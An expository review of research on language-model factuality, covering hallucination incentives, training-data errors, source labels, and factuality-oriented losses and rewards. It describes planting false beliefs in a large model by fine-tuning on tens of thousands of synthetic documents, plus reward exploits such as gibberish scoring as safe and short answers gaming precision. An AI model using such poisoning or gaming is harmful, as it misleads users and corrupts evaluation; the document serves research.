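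A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be a terrible match for the text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, since whenever δ is large the model could lower its loss by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. Kalai and colleagues therefore confine their claim to pretrained models, and say that later training could teach a model to abstain. They think current tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess always had the better expected score. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. (They give the penalty at 0.75 as 2 points, but their formula makes it 3.)

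The proof assumes that the training text is true. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala (2024) went further and defined a fact as anything the document distribution contained, with no separate notion of truth. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it states something that Wikipedia doesn't contain, so it can repeat Wikipedia's mistakes without hallucinating. The 2025 paper does separate valid statements from false ones, but it only briefly discusses errors copied from the training text, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out".

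Many texts discuss bats' eyesight, but most are wrong, which a filter can fix. A filter can't supply birthdays that are missing from the text, and a careless one could create more gaps. If it discarded true statements along with false ones, some facts that used to appear twice would appear once, and others would disappear.

### Consistent falsehoods

No filter will catch every falsehood, and Krestnikov's experiments with small models suggest that consistent falsehoods do the most damage. When 60% of the solutions contained errors that all followed one false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. At 80%, it did so in 90% of pairs. Random errors did less harm. With four randomly wrong solutions for every correct one, the model put 36.1% of its probability on the correct solution, compared with the 20% expected from a model that only copied frequencies.

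Krestnikov found much the same with Wikipedia paragraphs. In half of them, a program made the same substitutions throughout, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models showed no preference for the real versions, choosing them in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs. He points out that a filter that relies on diversity could miss coordinated errors. It would mostly remove scattered mistakes, which these models partly resisted anyway.

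Much larger models also absorb a consistent falsehood. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each claim, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that supported it, such as news articles and textbooks, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. They then tested whether the model used the claim in tasks that didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven.

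The model usually did, and it also defended the claim against a second model that argued the opposite. Telling it that it had just been trained on something false made only a slight difference. The false belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and larger models were at least as susceptible as smaller ones.

False claims were harder to train into the model when they contradicted what it had already learned, and hardest when they contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A model trained on that claim used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text. The document counts don't translate directly to pretraining, because here the falsehood filled half the training text.

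### Words that go together

True text can also teach less than it appears to. A model that reads "the capital of France is Paris" may learn only that "Paris" tends to follow "France" and "capital", without learning what the sentence claims. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, set out to separate these two kinds of learning. (This isn't the Zhang of *ERNIE*.)

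The training texts used invented countries, capital cities and animals for which the cities were famous, so that no model could already know the facts. One set of texts stated each fact directly, in ten different wordings. The other set linked the names only through a temporary clue. To teach that Paris is the capital of France, for example, such a text would say that London is red, Paris is green and Rome is blue, and then that the capital of France is green. London and Rome appear with France as often as Paris does, so counting which words occur together does not give the answer.

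Two ratios distinguished the two kinds of learning. The comparison ratio divides the probability of "Paris" after "the capital city of France is" by the probability of "London" after the same words. The negation ratio divides the same probability of "Paris" by its probability after "the capital city of France is *not*". A model that has learned the fact should score well above 1 on both. Models trained on the direct statements had high comparison ratios but negation ratios close to 1, meaning that they gave "Paris" about the same probability with or without the "not". Models trained on the indirect texts scored well on both.

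The difference also appeared when the models had to use the facts. These are the accuracies for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3:

| Task | Direct statements (%) | Indirect texts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a simple question | 100 | 100 |
| Choose from several answers | 58.2 | 98.8 |
| Name the city, given the animal | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Use a fact in common-sense reasoning | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| Combine two facts | 38.8 | 92.5 |

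A test of only simple questions would show no difference between the two models. The gap was smaller for real facts recently added to Wikipedia, where the indirect texts raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.6% on questions that combine facts.

Zhang and colleagues also located the two kinds of learning in different parts of the network. Undoing the changes to the middle layers removed most of what the direct statements had taught about simple questions, while the more flexible knowledge was in the lowest third of the layers. They therefore trained a model on ordinary text, reset the upper two-thirds of its layers to their old values, and trained it again. Accuracy on combining two invented facts rose from 38.8% to 51.2%, still far below what the indirect texts achieved.

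These experiments concern fine-tuning on small amounts of text. Pretraining presents common facts in many more forms, so a model may get past word association without help. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025), for example, models first relied on which words and objects appeared together, but their later progress diverged from those statistics. Rewriting a whole corpus in the indirect style would also be a major project, which Zhang and colleagues leave to others. The style doesn't favour truth over falsehood either, so colour puzzles that assumed bats were blind would presumably teach that misconception just as thoroughly.

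### Tags for reliable text

If developers can't remove a false text, they might mark it and hope that the model learns less from it. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tests whether ordinary training can produce this effect.

Researchers fine-tuned Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions and answers about famous people whose names they had replaced with meaningless aliases. Separate training examples defined each alias as a particular person, and each began with one of two tags, both random strings of six characters. After the first tag, the definition always agreed with the answers. If it defined "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". After the second tag, the definition never agreed with the answers, so it might define an alias as Socrates when every answer about that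 alias fitted somebody else.

In a second stage, the model read only definitions of new aliases, some with the first tag and some with the second. It then answered questions about the aliases with the reliable tag better, even though nothing in the second stage indicated which tag to trust. The first stage had changed how much the model learned from each kind of text. The differences were small but statistically significant. They became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and were larger in bigger models.

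Even with the tags, the model partly absorbed the unreliable definitions in the first stage, although they made its answers slightly worse. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the first tag mostly reliable, the model absorbed the false definitions with that tag more than the true definitions with the other tag. For reasons that remain unexplained, when asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable one.

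"Reliable" here means useful for predicting the rest of the training text. In the experiment, the reliable text was also true, because the researchers designed the questions that way. On the web, a page of proverbs about blind bats may agree with more pages than a zoology paper does, so a model could learn to treat the proverbs as reliable. For a tag to indicate truth, someone has to check many of the claims that carry it.

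Ordinary signs of authority may not work as tags. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their false documents so that the claims came from well-known people and institutions, from believable invented ones, or from nobody in particular. Measured belief in the claims was the same in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. It mattered much more whether the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim clearly. The two studies are compatible because the names in these documents had never distinguished true claims from false ones during fine-tuning, and no document contradicted the others.

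### Source labels at scale

Labelling every document on the web as true or false is impractical, but developers usually know where each one came from. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tested putting the source's web address at the start of each document, then leaving the addresses out for the last part of training so that the finished model could work without them. This made pretraining up to 33% faster. Giving the model a suitable address with a question also improved its performance and could reduce harmful output.

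A web address helps a model distinguish an encyclopaedia from a joke site, and so predict the text of both more accurately. It does not directly show whether the text is true. The benefit comes when a user or developer asks for text in the style of the encyclopaedia. The experiments did not establish why the labels help or how they interact with post-training, which nearly all chatbots go through.

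Labels can also make a model worse at reading unlabelled text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages with known rules, where the label revealed which rules had produced a text. Models trained with labels were worse at working out the rules from a short unlabelled prompt, presumably because they could usually rely on the label during training. With longer prompts, they did as well as models trained without labels.

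*JT-Safe-V2* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 35 billion parameters whose training documents start with information about their source, subject, date and credibility. The training loss excludes these labels, so the model learns to use them but not to write them. Other annotations describe the reasoning in a document and why somebody might read it. Feng and colleagues found a similar problem with this model, which often failed to use this background information when a user's instruction was brief. They added a further round of fine-tuning with standing instructions that ask for careful, safe answers.

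JT-Safe-V2 scored 94.91 on the BBQ test of stereotyped answers (higher is better), the best result in a comparison with models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. But all the models scored around 94 to 95, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the margin is small. The models also differ in their data, size and post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. That would require training the same model on the same documents without them.

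### Text that says it is false

The most direct label is a statement that the text is untrue. But a model fine-tuned on documents that open and close with a notice that they are fictional can still treat most of their claims as fact. One possible reason, given the negation ratios, is that the model has mainly learned which words go together, so it learns much the same from "the capital is not Copperton" as from "the capital is Copperton".

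The training loss may also explain why a model can learn a false claim from labelled documents. Suppose that every document about the claim carries a notice. The model can predict these documents perfectly either by learning to make the claim when there is a notice or by learning the claim itself. Both solutions get the same loss, because no document shows what to say about the subject when the notice is absent. Unlabelled texts that contradict the claim would give the first solution a lower loss. Pretraining data contains such texts for many well-known falsehoods, but it may contain none for a new rumour.

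Slocum and colleagues saw a similar result with a neutral marker. Their models tended to bring up the planted claim in unrelated conversations, so they began every synthetic document with the same short marker and excluded it from the loss. The models then mentioned the claim less often, but their belief in it stayed about as strong.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues suggest more thorough labelling in their 2025 proposal for a "Scientist AI", which would separate "someone said X" from "X". Applied to the 100 texts about bats, this would replace 70 false statements that bats are blind with 70 true statements that someone wrote that they are. The corpus would then contain no direct claims about bats, true or false. Next-token prediction on the new sentences would teach the model how often people make each claim. To work out whether bats are blind, the model would need some account of why people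 write what they do.

The answer can depend entirely on whether the writers judged independently. Suppose each writer is right 60% of the time and both claims start out equally likely. If all the writers judged independently, 70 texts for blindness and 30 for sight favour blindness by about 11 million to one. If the 70 all repeat a single old saying, they count as one judgement against 30 independent ones, and the evidence favours sight by about 128,000 to one.

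## Changing the pretraining loss to reward facts

Instead of relabelling the text, developers could leave it alone and change the loss. The simplest way is to add a term that falls as the model gives more probability to the true answer, whatever the text happens to say. For the 100 texts about bats, 30 of which are right, the loss becomes

−(0.70 ln(1 − q) + 0.30 ln q) − w ln q

where q is again the probability of the true claim and w is the weight on the fact. Setting the derivative to zero gives

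q = (0.30 + w) / (1 + w)

| Weight on the fact, w | Best probability for the truth | Average loss on the 100 texts (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 1.64 |
| 69 | 0.99 | 3.23 |

With a weight of 1, the fact counts for as much as all 100 texts together, and the falsehood still has a probability of 0.35. Raising the truth's probability to 0.90 takes a weight of 6, which is equivalent to adding 600 true texts about bats. (Counting every true text seven times, as in the earlier example, is equivalent to a weight of 1.8.) The falsehood's probability is 0.70/(1 + w), which falls quickly at first and then slowly, so making the truth nearly certain takes a very large weight. The last column shows that as the model becomes more accurate about bats, it gets worse at predicting what people write about them.

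These weights are relative to the amount of writing on the subject. A fixed bonus for every fact would correct obscure errors but barely change the most widespread ones. Suppose the bonus were worth 600 true texts. That would be enough for bats if there were 100 texts about their eyesight. If there were 100,000, with the same 70% wrong, the best probability for the truth would rise only from 0.300 to 0.304.

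Someone also has to supply the true answers and decide where the extra term applies. For example, the correct continuation of "Many people believe that bats are" is "blind", even though bats can see.

### Weighting the end of the sentence

In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) described an early method that needed no list of facts. They treated Wikipedia as true and changed how much each of its words counted in training.

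One of their examples is the false sentence "Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister". Nothing is wrong with it as far as "is", and the mistake comes in the words that follow. Ordinary training gives the beginning and the end of a sentence equal weight. Lee and colleagues' sentence-completion loss ignores the tokens before a cut-off point t and trains the model only on the rest:

L = −Σ ln q(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), summed over i ≥ t

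The paper tests placing the cut-off halfway through the sentence, at a random point, and at the grammatical root. All three worked about equally well, so it recommends the halfway point.

Developers usually cut long documents into pieces for training, so a sentence from the article on Barack Obama may say that "he" served as a senator from Illinois without showing who "he" is. Lee and colleagues also changed the training text by putting the article's title, which they call a topic prefix, in front of every sentence.

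Neither change favours truth in itself. The method favours facts only because it trains on Wikipedia. If the training text said that bats are blind, the sentence-completion loss would concentrate on the word "blind".

The researchers tested each model by giving it the opening of a text and comparing its continuation with the relevant Wikipedia article. The named-entity error is the share of names in the continuation that don't appear in the article. They also used a second model to judge what share of continuations followed from a sentence in the article. On a sample of 200 continuations, both measures agreed well with one researcher's judgements (correlations of −0.77 and 0.81), but much less well with a majority vote that included two crowd workers (−0.46 and 0.47).

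| Model and further training | Named-entity error (%) | Supported continuations (%) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, none | 52.4 | 2.9 | 0.88 |
| Wikipedia alone | 52.5 | 2.8 | 0.85 |
| Wikipedia with topic prefixes | 34.4 | 4.2 | 0.84 |
| Topic prefixes and new loss | 31.6 | 7.6 | 0.81 |
| 530 billion parameters, none | 33.3 | 11.8 | 0.90 |
| Topic prefixes and new loss | 18.3 | 19.3 | 0.68 |

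Further training on Wikipedia alone made almost no difference, so cleaner text was not enough. The topic prefixes produced most of the fall in named-entity error, and the new loss accounted for less than 3 points of it in the smaller model. The loss had a larger effect on the share of supported continuations, which rose from 4.2% to 7.6%.

Lee and colleagues' best named-entity error for the large model, 14.5%, combines the new training with a new way of choosing words. Standard sampling picks at random from the smallest set of most likely words that covers 90% of the probability. Their version shrinks that share by a tenth with every token, down to a floor of 30%, and resets it at the start of each sentence. This made the output more accurate but more repetitive. Diversity, which measures how many different four-token sequences the model produces, dropped to 0.33.

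The trained model was also better at producing factual text after a false prompt. One prompt claimed that drinking too much alcohol can prevent cancer. The original 530-billion-parameter model, when it always chose the most likely word, made the same claim about red meat, sugar and fat. With the new training and the new sampling, it continued with text about radiotherapy and surgery instead. Across all the false prompts, the training alone reduced the model's named-entity error from 40.5% to 21.7%.

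Part of this improvement may be stylistic. The models trained on Wikipedia with the article titles attached, and the test checked whether they used the names in Wikipedia articles, so a model that had only learned to write like an encyclopaedia would do well. The test is also a poor measure of popular misconceptions, because a claim like "bats are blind" contains no names. Lee and colleagues found that larger models made fewer errors on their test, whereas on an earlier benchmark, TruthfulQA, larger models repeated more misconceptions than smaller ones. They attribute the difference to the kind of knowledge involved.

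In *FACTPEGASUS*, Wan and Bansal (2022) changed the pretraining of a summarisation model so that it learned to produce sentences that an automatic checker rated as consistent with the rest of the document. This promotes faithfulness to the document, not factuality.

### Common answers that crowd out rare ones

A bonus for the true answer lowers the probability of every wrong answer by the same proportion. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly from Alibaba, also further lowers the probability of the wrong answers that the model is most likely to give. KEPLER instead contrasted true triples with random ones, most of which were absurd.

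The main concern is rare facts. In one example, a body of text contains "Brand A shoes are red" 1,000 times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue". A model may then learn that shoes are red and ignore the brand, because doing so barely raises its loss. Over 1,001 such texts, a model that always gave "red" a probability of 1,000/1,001 would have an average loss of 0.008 nats, compared with zero for a model that predicted both colours perfectly.

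Liu and colleagues blame next-token prediction for this, but the example differs from the bats. Every text about Brand B is correct, so a model that matched the text perfectly would get Brand B right. With bats, the same model would give the falsehood a probability of 0.70. Both are cases of frequency bias, but learning the same text better would fix only the Brand B error, so success with rare facts doesn't show that a method can correct a popular mistake.

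The training starts with a triple, such as (Florence, capital of, Arno), which a program turns into the question "What is the capital of Arno?" (Arno was a department of Napoleon's empire.) The model then answers by beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step and extends them all. This produces a ranked list of complete answers with their probabilities. Liu and colleagues remove the correct answer, which leaves the model's most likely mistakes, such as "Rome".

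In practice they combine these lists. For each type of question, they take the 20 wrong answers that the model gives most often, and pair every correct answer with five of them at random. They then train the model on the pairs with DPO and add the ordinary next-token loss on the correct answer:

L = L_DPO + λ L_NTP

The ordinary loss matters because DPO responds only to relative changes. Suppose the right answer, "Florence", has a probability of 0.001 and the wrong one, "Rome", 0.5. With β at 0.1, the value Liu and colleagues used, raising "Florence" to 0.1 lowers the DPO loss from 0.69 to 0.49. Lowering "Rome" to 0.005 and leaving "Florence" at 0.001 lowers the loss by the same amount, even though the model is no more likely to give the right answer.

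The main test was PopQA, a set of questions made from Wikidata triples, many of them about obscure people, places and works.

| Accuracy on PopQA (%) | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.05 | 16.32 | 23.66 |
| DPO alone | 9.67 | 13.08 | 15.68 |
| Ordinary continued training alone | 29.97 | 38.53 | 13.40 |
| Iterative RPO, an earlier method | 32.50 | 41.23 | 33.83 |
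| PretrainRL | 37.69 | 48.61 | 50.16 |

DPO alone made all three models less accurate on PopQA. On another set of Wikidata questions it made all three more accurate, raising Qwen3-4B from 20.65% to 33.84%, but PretrainRL did better, at 46.20%. For the two smaller Qwen models, ordinary continued training on the correct answers produced most of the improvement on PopQA, and the pairs added another 8 to 10 points. But continued training alone nearly halved Llama 3's accuracy. Qwen3-14B, the largest model tested, rose from 19.41% to 63.44%.

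The choice of wrong answers seems to matter. When Liu and colleagues took them from the most popular answers in the dataset instead of the model's own output, Qwen3-4B reached only 24.75%, worse than continued training with no wrong answers. However, the table for this comparison has a mistake. Its figures for the original models are the ones the paper gives elsewhere for a different dataset, EntityQuestions.

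### The training questions were the test questions

Liu and colleagues used PopQA for both training and testing. After removing duplicates, they had about 13,000 questions, each of which they included three times in the training data. They do not mention holding any back for the test, so the accuracy figures measure how many facts a model could repeat shortly after training on them. Qwen3-4B's score of 37.69% is less impressive given that it had trained on the answers. They also claim that PretrainRL beats several larger commercial models on PopQA, but this comparison favours a model that has just been trained on the questions.

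The comparison with continued training is fair, since both methods used the same facts. It shows that the pairs help a model retain the facts it is trained on, which is useful for teaching it the contents of a database. It doesn't show that the model became more accurate about anything else. Testing that would require questions on other facts, including some to which the popular answer is correct, because training a model not to say "Rome" when the answer is Florence could also make it less likely to say "Rome" when that is correct.

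Liu and colleagues believe that the models had already stored many of these rare facts. When they asked an untrained model what the Peruvian town of Yungay is the capital of, the correct answer (Yungay Province) was 29th on its list of 50. They take this as a sign of latent memory. But that answer's probability was about 5.6 × 10⁻³³, and a model could produce "Yungay Province" just by repeating the name in the question.

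They also argue that this training belongs in pretraining, because a finished chatbot's knowledge is more rigid. Their own results support this only slightly. A post-trained version of Qwen3-4B gained 22.5 points on PopQA, compared with 24.6 for the pretrained version. The term "pretraining" also applies only loosely, since the method continues training a model that has already been pretrained.

To check for side effects, they ran Qwen3-4B on five tests of general ability. They also tested a version trained by supervised fine-tuning, which is ordinary training on questions and answers.

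| Test | Original | PretrainRL | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval (exams in Chinese) | 50.81 | 49.06 | 29.38 |
| MMLU (exams in English) | 52.39 | 52.01 | 31.76 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 14.46 | 17.22 | 0.26 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 83.62 | 80.97 | 0.53 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 71.80 | 66.07 | 4.02 |

Liu and colleagues say that PretrainRL caused no "noticeable decline in overall performance". The average fell by only about 1.6 points, but the score on BBH fell by 5.7, and the score on school arithmetic by 2.7. They report a single run, so some of this could be chance, including the improvement on MATH. Still, a loss of almost 6 points in reasoning is noticeable, and it is large enough to matter in a model whose purpose is to be generally useful. (Why teaching a model facts can damage its other skills is a separate question.)

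Supervised fine-tuning did far worse, but it is a poor baseline. The fine-tuned model went from solving 84% of arithmetic problems to almost none, probably because it picked up a bad habit, such as answering in one or two words without working anything out. Continued training with the ordinary loss, scored on the same five tests, would be a more useful comparison for anyone deciding whether to use PretrainRL.

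Liu and colleagues call their principle "debiasing then learning", where the bias is frequency bias. They did not test social bias, and it is hard to see how their method would apply to it, because DPO needs a correct answer to prefer. There is a correct answer to "What is the capital of Arno?", but not to whether an unnamed nurse is a man or a woman. The method could teach a model that a particular nurse is a man without changing its expectations about nurses in general.

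### Rewarding whole passages

PretrainRL can reward only the facts on its list, and most text has no list of correct answers. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta used a stronger language model to judge whatever the model in training wrote (*Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, 2026). They call the method self-improving pretraining because they assume each generation of models will help train the next.

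The method divides each training document into pieces of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. At each step the model reads the document so far and writes several versions of the next piece. A judge model that has already been through post-training scores these versions. Depending on the experiment, it also scores the human author's original piece and another model's rewrite of it. The highest-scoring version becomes the preferred answer in a DPO pair, and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected answer. The updated model then writes new versions, and the process repeats.

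Self-improving pretraining has an advantage over filtering. If developers remove every document that contains something false or offensive, the model never learns what to do when a user writes something similar. Self-improving pretraining keeps the bad beginning of such a document and teaches the model to continue it well.

Tan and colleagues mostly worked with a Llama 2 model of 1.4 billion parameters. To train for factuality, they had the model write 16 versions of each piece of text and used OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The judge gave each version 1 if it contained no hallucination, 0.5 for a possible one and 0 for a definite one. It also compared every pair of versions for general quality, which takes 120 comparisons per piece. They accept that the method is slower than next-token prediction. It also seems to need many versions, since the average factuality score reached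 46.2 with two, 48.8 with four and 57.6 with all 16.

Tan and colleagues emphasise a relative gain of 36.2%, from the model's score of 42.3 before continued training to 57.6. A better comparison is with the same model after ordinary continued training, which scored 44.0, making the relative gain 31%. Both percentages are difficult to interpret because the average combines different kinds of score.

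| Factuality test | Original | Ordinary continued training | Self-improving pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, scored by the judge | 36.6 | 35.4 | 63.5 |
| FActScore biographies, share of wins | 50.0 | 48.9 | 69.3 |
| HaluEval questions, share of wins | 50.1 | 51.4 | 58.5 |
| HaluEval dialogue, share of wins | 50.0 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
| HaluEval summaries, share of wins | 50.0 | 61.5 | 84.7 |
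| TruthfulQA, one correct choice | 22.4 | 21.5 | 27.7 |
| TruthfulQA, several correct choices | 35.9 | 35.5 | 42.5 |

In four of these tests, the judge compared two models' answers and chose the more accurate one, so the original model scores about 50 by definition. GPT-OSS-120B was the judge in both training and the first five tests, so some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that this judge tends to choose. One result suggests that its choices don't depend only on factual accuracy. An untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model won 70.5% of the comparisons on biographies, but between 8% and 15% of those on HaluEval. A much larger and newer model is unlikely to be that much worse than Llama at facts.

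The TruthfulQA results are more convincing. TruthfulQA is a multiple-choice test with a fixed answer key, and its questions about popular misconceptions make it the closest of these tests to the bats example. Self-improving pretraining scored 6 to 7 points higher than ordinary continued training. This is good evidence that the method reduces the kind of error that next-token prediction encourages, though the model still chose wrongly on 72% of the questions with one correct choice.

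In Tan and colleagues' tests, the factuality-trained model improved on all eight standard benchmarks of general ability, which cover reading, common sense and school science. Its average rose from 47.6 to 50.5, whereas ordinary continued training lowered the average to 46.8. However, a model this small has few advanced skills to lose. It scored 26.4% on MMLU before the factuality training and 27.9% after, and guessing among the four options would score 25%. The benchmarks also don't include BBH, the reasoning test on which PretrainRL lost the most, or a dedicated mathematics test such as GSM8K.

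Tan and colleagues trained some models from scratch, but only for safety. Their factuality result comes from further training of an existing model, as do Lee's and Liu's. None of the three groups has shown what happens when a model learns from the beginning with a loss that favours facts, which is closer to what Resnik proposes.

### A judge that trusts the human text

The factuality judge receives the model's version alongside the human author's, which its instructions describe as "assumed accurate ground truth". This is a strange assumption for a method meant to improve on human text. If the author wrote that bats are blind, the judge is instructed to treat that as correct.

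A made-up case shows how much damage this could do. Suppose the judge always preferred the answer that agreed with the human author. In the 100 texts about bats, the falsehood would win 70% of its comparisons with the truth. DPO's loss is at its lowest when the odds of the falsehood equal the old odds multiplied by

(0.70 / 0.30)^(1/β)

With β at 0.1, this factor is about 4,800, and the probability of the truth would fall from 0.30 to below 0.0001. Next-token prediction reproduces a 70% majority as a probability of 0.70, but preference training with this judge would raise that probability to near certainty.

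The real instructions are less extreme, because they let the judge accept a statement supported by the earlier text, the human continuation or its own reliable general knowledge. "Bats are blind" would therefore pass whenever the author had written it. "Bats can see" would pass as general knowledge, but the instructions also class a direct contradiction of the human continuation as a definite hallucination, and they don't set which rule takes priority. The true statement would therefore earn, at best, the same reward as the false one. The method can still correct the model's own inventions, and the TruthfulQA scores suggest that it does more than copy popular errors, but it doesn't favour facts over usage when the two conflict.

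Tan and colleagues chose this design because judges assessed a model's writing better when they had the human continuation as a reference. They tested several judges on 200 passages of web text, with and without that reference. They also asked the judges to assess the human continuations with nothing to compare them to. With the version of the instructions that Tan and colleagues eventually adopted, GPT-OSS-120B found definite hallucinations in 21% of the human continuations, GPT-4o in 2%, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters in none.

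These judges assessed the same passages, so at least some of them were badly wrong. If GPT-OSS-120B was right, a fifth of the passages it had to treat as accurate during training contained clear errors. If GPT-4o was right, GPT-OSS-120B would often reject true statements when judging from its own knowledge, and a model trained on its judgements would learn to avoid them. Tan and colleagues checked some judgements by hand and thought GPT-4o was the best of the three. That favours the second explanation and helps explain why they provided a reference. It also means that none of the open models they tried was good enough to overrule human text reliably.

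Safety training used a different judge, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, which rated a passage's safety without treating the human version as automatically acceptable. The average safety score rose from 76.9 to 91.1, a relative gain of 18.5%. Of the five tests in that average, ToxiGen is the closest to social bias. It contains subtly hateful statements about minority groups, and the model's score for continuing them safely rose from 80.1 to 93.1. The model therefore wrote fewer offensive things about these groups, but it could still refer to a nurse as "she" by default, because a sentence like "The nurse said she was tired" is safe.

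Safety scores can also be misleading. The highest in the study, 99.5, went to a model that had trained on its own output with no judge to choose between versions. It had collapsed into writing meaningless strings of words and symbols, which scored as safe because they contained nothing offensive. Gibberish contains no factual errors either, so a factuality reward also needs a safeguard against it. Tan and colleagues combined both rewards with a score for quality.

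They also report that optimising for safety does not optimise for factuality, or the reverse, and that developers who want both have to reward both. This weakens the hope that training a model to be accurate would also make it less prejudiced.

The method's rewriting model could put facts above usage more directly. It is instructed to correct factual mistakes as well as unsafe content, so it could replace "bats are blind" with an accurate sentence, and the judge could then use the corrected version as its reference. Tan and colleagues used the rewriter only for safety. Using it for facts would require a rewriter that knows more than the people who wrote the text and doesn't introduce its own mistakes. The disagreement between their three judges suggests that this would be hard to verify.

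## Rewarding factual answers after pretraining

Once a model can answer questions, developers can check its answers and train it on the results. Factuality methods replace the human raters used in ordinary preference tuning with a program that splits an answer into claims, searches for evidence on each one and scores the answer based on what it finds. Unlike the judge in Tan and colleagues' pretraining method, this program doesn't have to treat a human-written passage as correct.

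### Preference pairs without human labels

Checking by hand is slow and expensive. Professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes over one machine-written biography, and labelling 505 of them cost about $2,000. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, automated the work. For a prompt such as "Write a biography of Yo-Yo Ma", their procedure has four steps:

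1. The model writes ten biographies.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each biography into atomic claims, which contain one fact each, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951" (false) and "Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace is Paris" (true).
3. A small Llama model, fine-tuned for fact-checking, compares each claim with the person's Wikipedia article. The biography's score is the share of claims that the article supports, which is the FActScore measure.
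4. In every pair of biographies with different scores, the higher-scoring one becomes the preferred answer for DPO. Ten biographies give up to 45 pairs.

After this training, 10.5% of the claims in Llama 2 7B's biographies were wrong, compared with 25.2% for Llama 2 Chat, the version that Meta had post-trained on human preferences. That is a 58% reduction. On questions about medical conditions, the error rate was 21.7% compared with 36.4%, a 40% reduction.

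These two percentages compare different models, since the factual version didn't start from Llama 2 Chat. When Tian and colleagues trained Llama 2 Chat itself, its error rate fell by 33% on biographies, to 16.9%, and by 13% on medical questions, to 31.8%. These reductions are better estimates of what the method adds to a finished chatbot.

Human raters, who relied on Wikipedia as the automatic scorer did, also found gains. They judged 58.2% of the claims in an earlier model's biographies to be accurate before the factuality training and 84.6% after it. However, the test covered only 59 people and 50 medical conditions, and its prompts closely resembled the training prompts.

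Tian and colleagues also tried a score that needs no evidence. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, a model answers it 20 times, and the claim's score is the share of answers that match the most common one. A model that is guessing gives scattered answers, so invented claims score low. Training on this score brought Llama 2's biographies to 84.6% correct. But the score doesn't help with shared misconceptions. The model from the bats example would answer yes to "Are bats blind?" about 14 times out of 20. "Bats are blind" and "bats can see" lead to much the same question, so both claims would score about 0.70.

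### Better answers that made a worse model

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, found that training a model on more factual answers that drew on outside sources made it less factual. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies twice, once from memory and once with retrieved documents, and then trained it on one set or the other.

| Llama 2 7B | FActScore |
|---|---|
| No further training | 39.1 |
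| No further training, with retrieved documents | 55.4 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies written from memory | 37.9 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies written with documents | 35.7 |
| DPO on its own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 |
| DPO that prefers biographies written with documents | 23.5 |

In the last row, every preferred biography came from the more accurate source, yet the model made 34.9 errors per biography, up from 22.0 before any training. Lin and colleagues think this is because the preferred biographies contained details that the model didn't know. It couldn't learn thousands of new facts from a few hundred examples, but it could learn to write sentences with that kind of detail.

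Ordinary post-training has the same weakness, since people write the example answers from their own knowledge. It also tends to reward longer answers, which contain more errors. Lin and colleagues built FLAME on these findings. In this method, a model sorts instructions into those that call for facts ("Please give me a brief history of coffee") and those that don't ("Tell me a story about a pig who goes to the moon"). For factual instructions, the model trains on its own answers, and DPO also uses pairs of answers ranked by the share of their claims that retrieved evidence supports. For other instructions, the model trains on the human answers and gets the usual reward for following instructions.

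In the main experiment, with Llama 2 70B, biographies from the model trained with FLAME scored 5.6 points higher on FActScore than those from the same model after standard post-training. A judge comparing general helpfulness preferred the FLAME model's answers 51.2% of the time.

### Precision and the incentive to write less

Factual precision is easy to exploit, because a model that makes one safe claim and stops has a perfect score. Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, therefore use a measure that also rewards quantity. If the evidence supports S of an answer's T claims, and K is the number of facts a reader is assumed to want, then

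P = S/T, R = min(1, S/K), F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

FactAlign sets K to 100, so an answer with a single true claim has a precision of 1 but an F1@100 of only 0.02. It counts an answer as good if its F1@100 is above 0.75, so even an answer with no false claims needs more than 60 claims to qualify.

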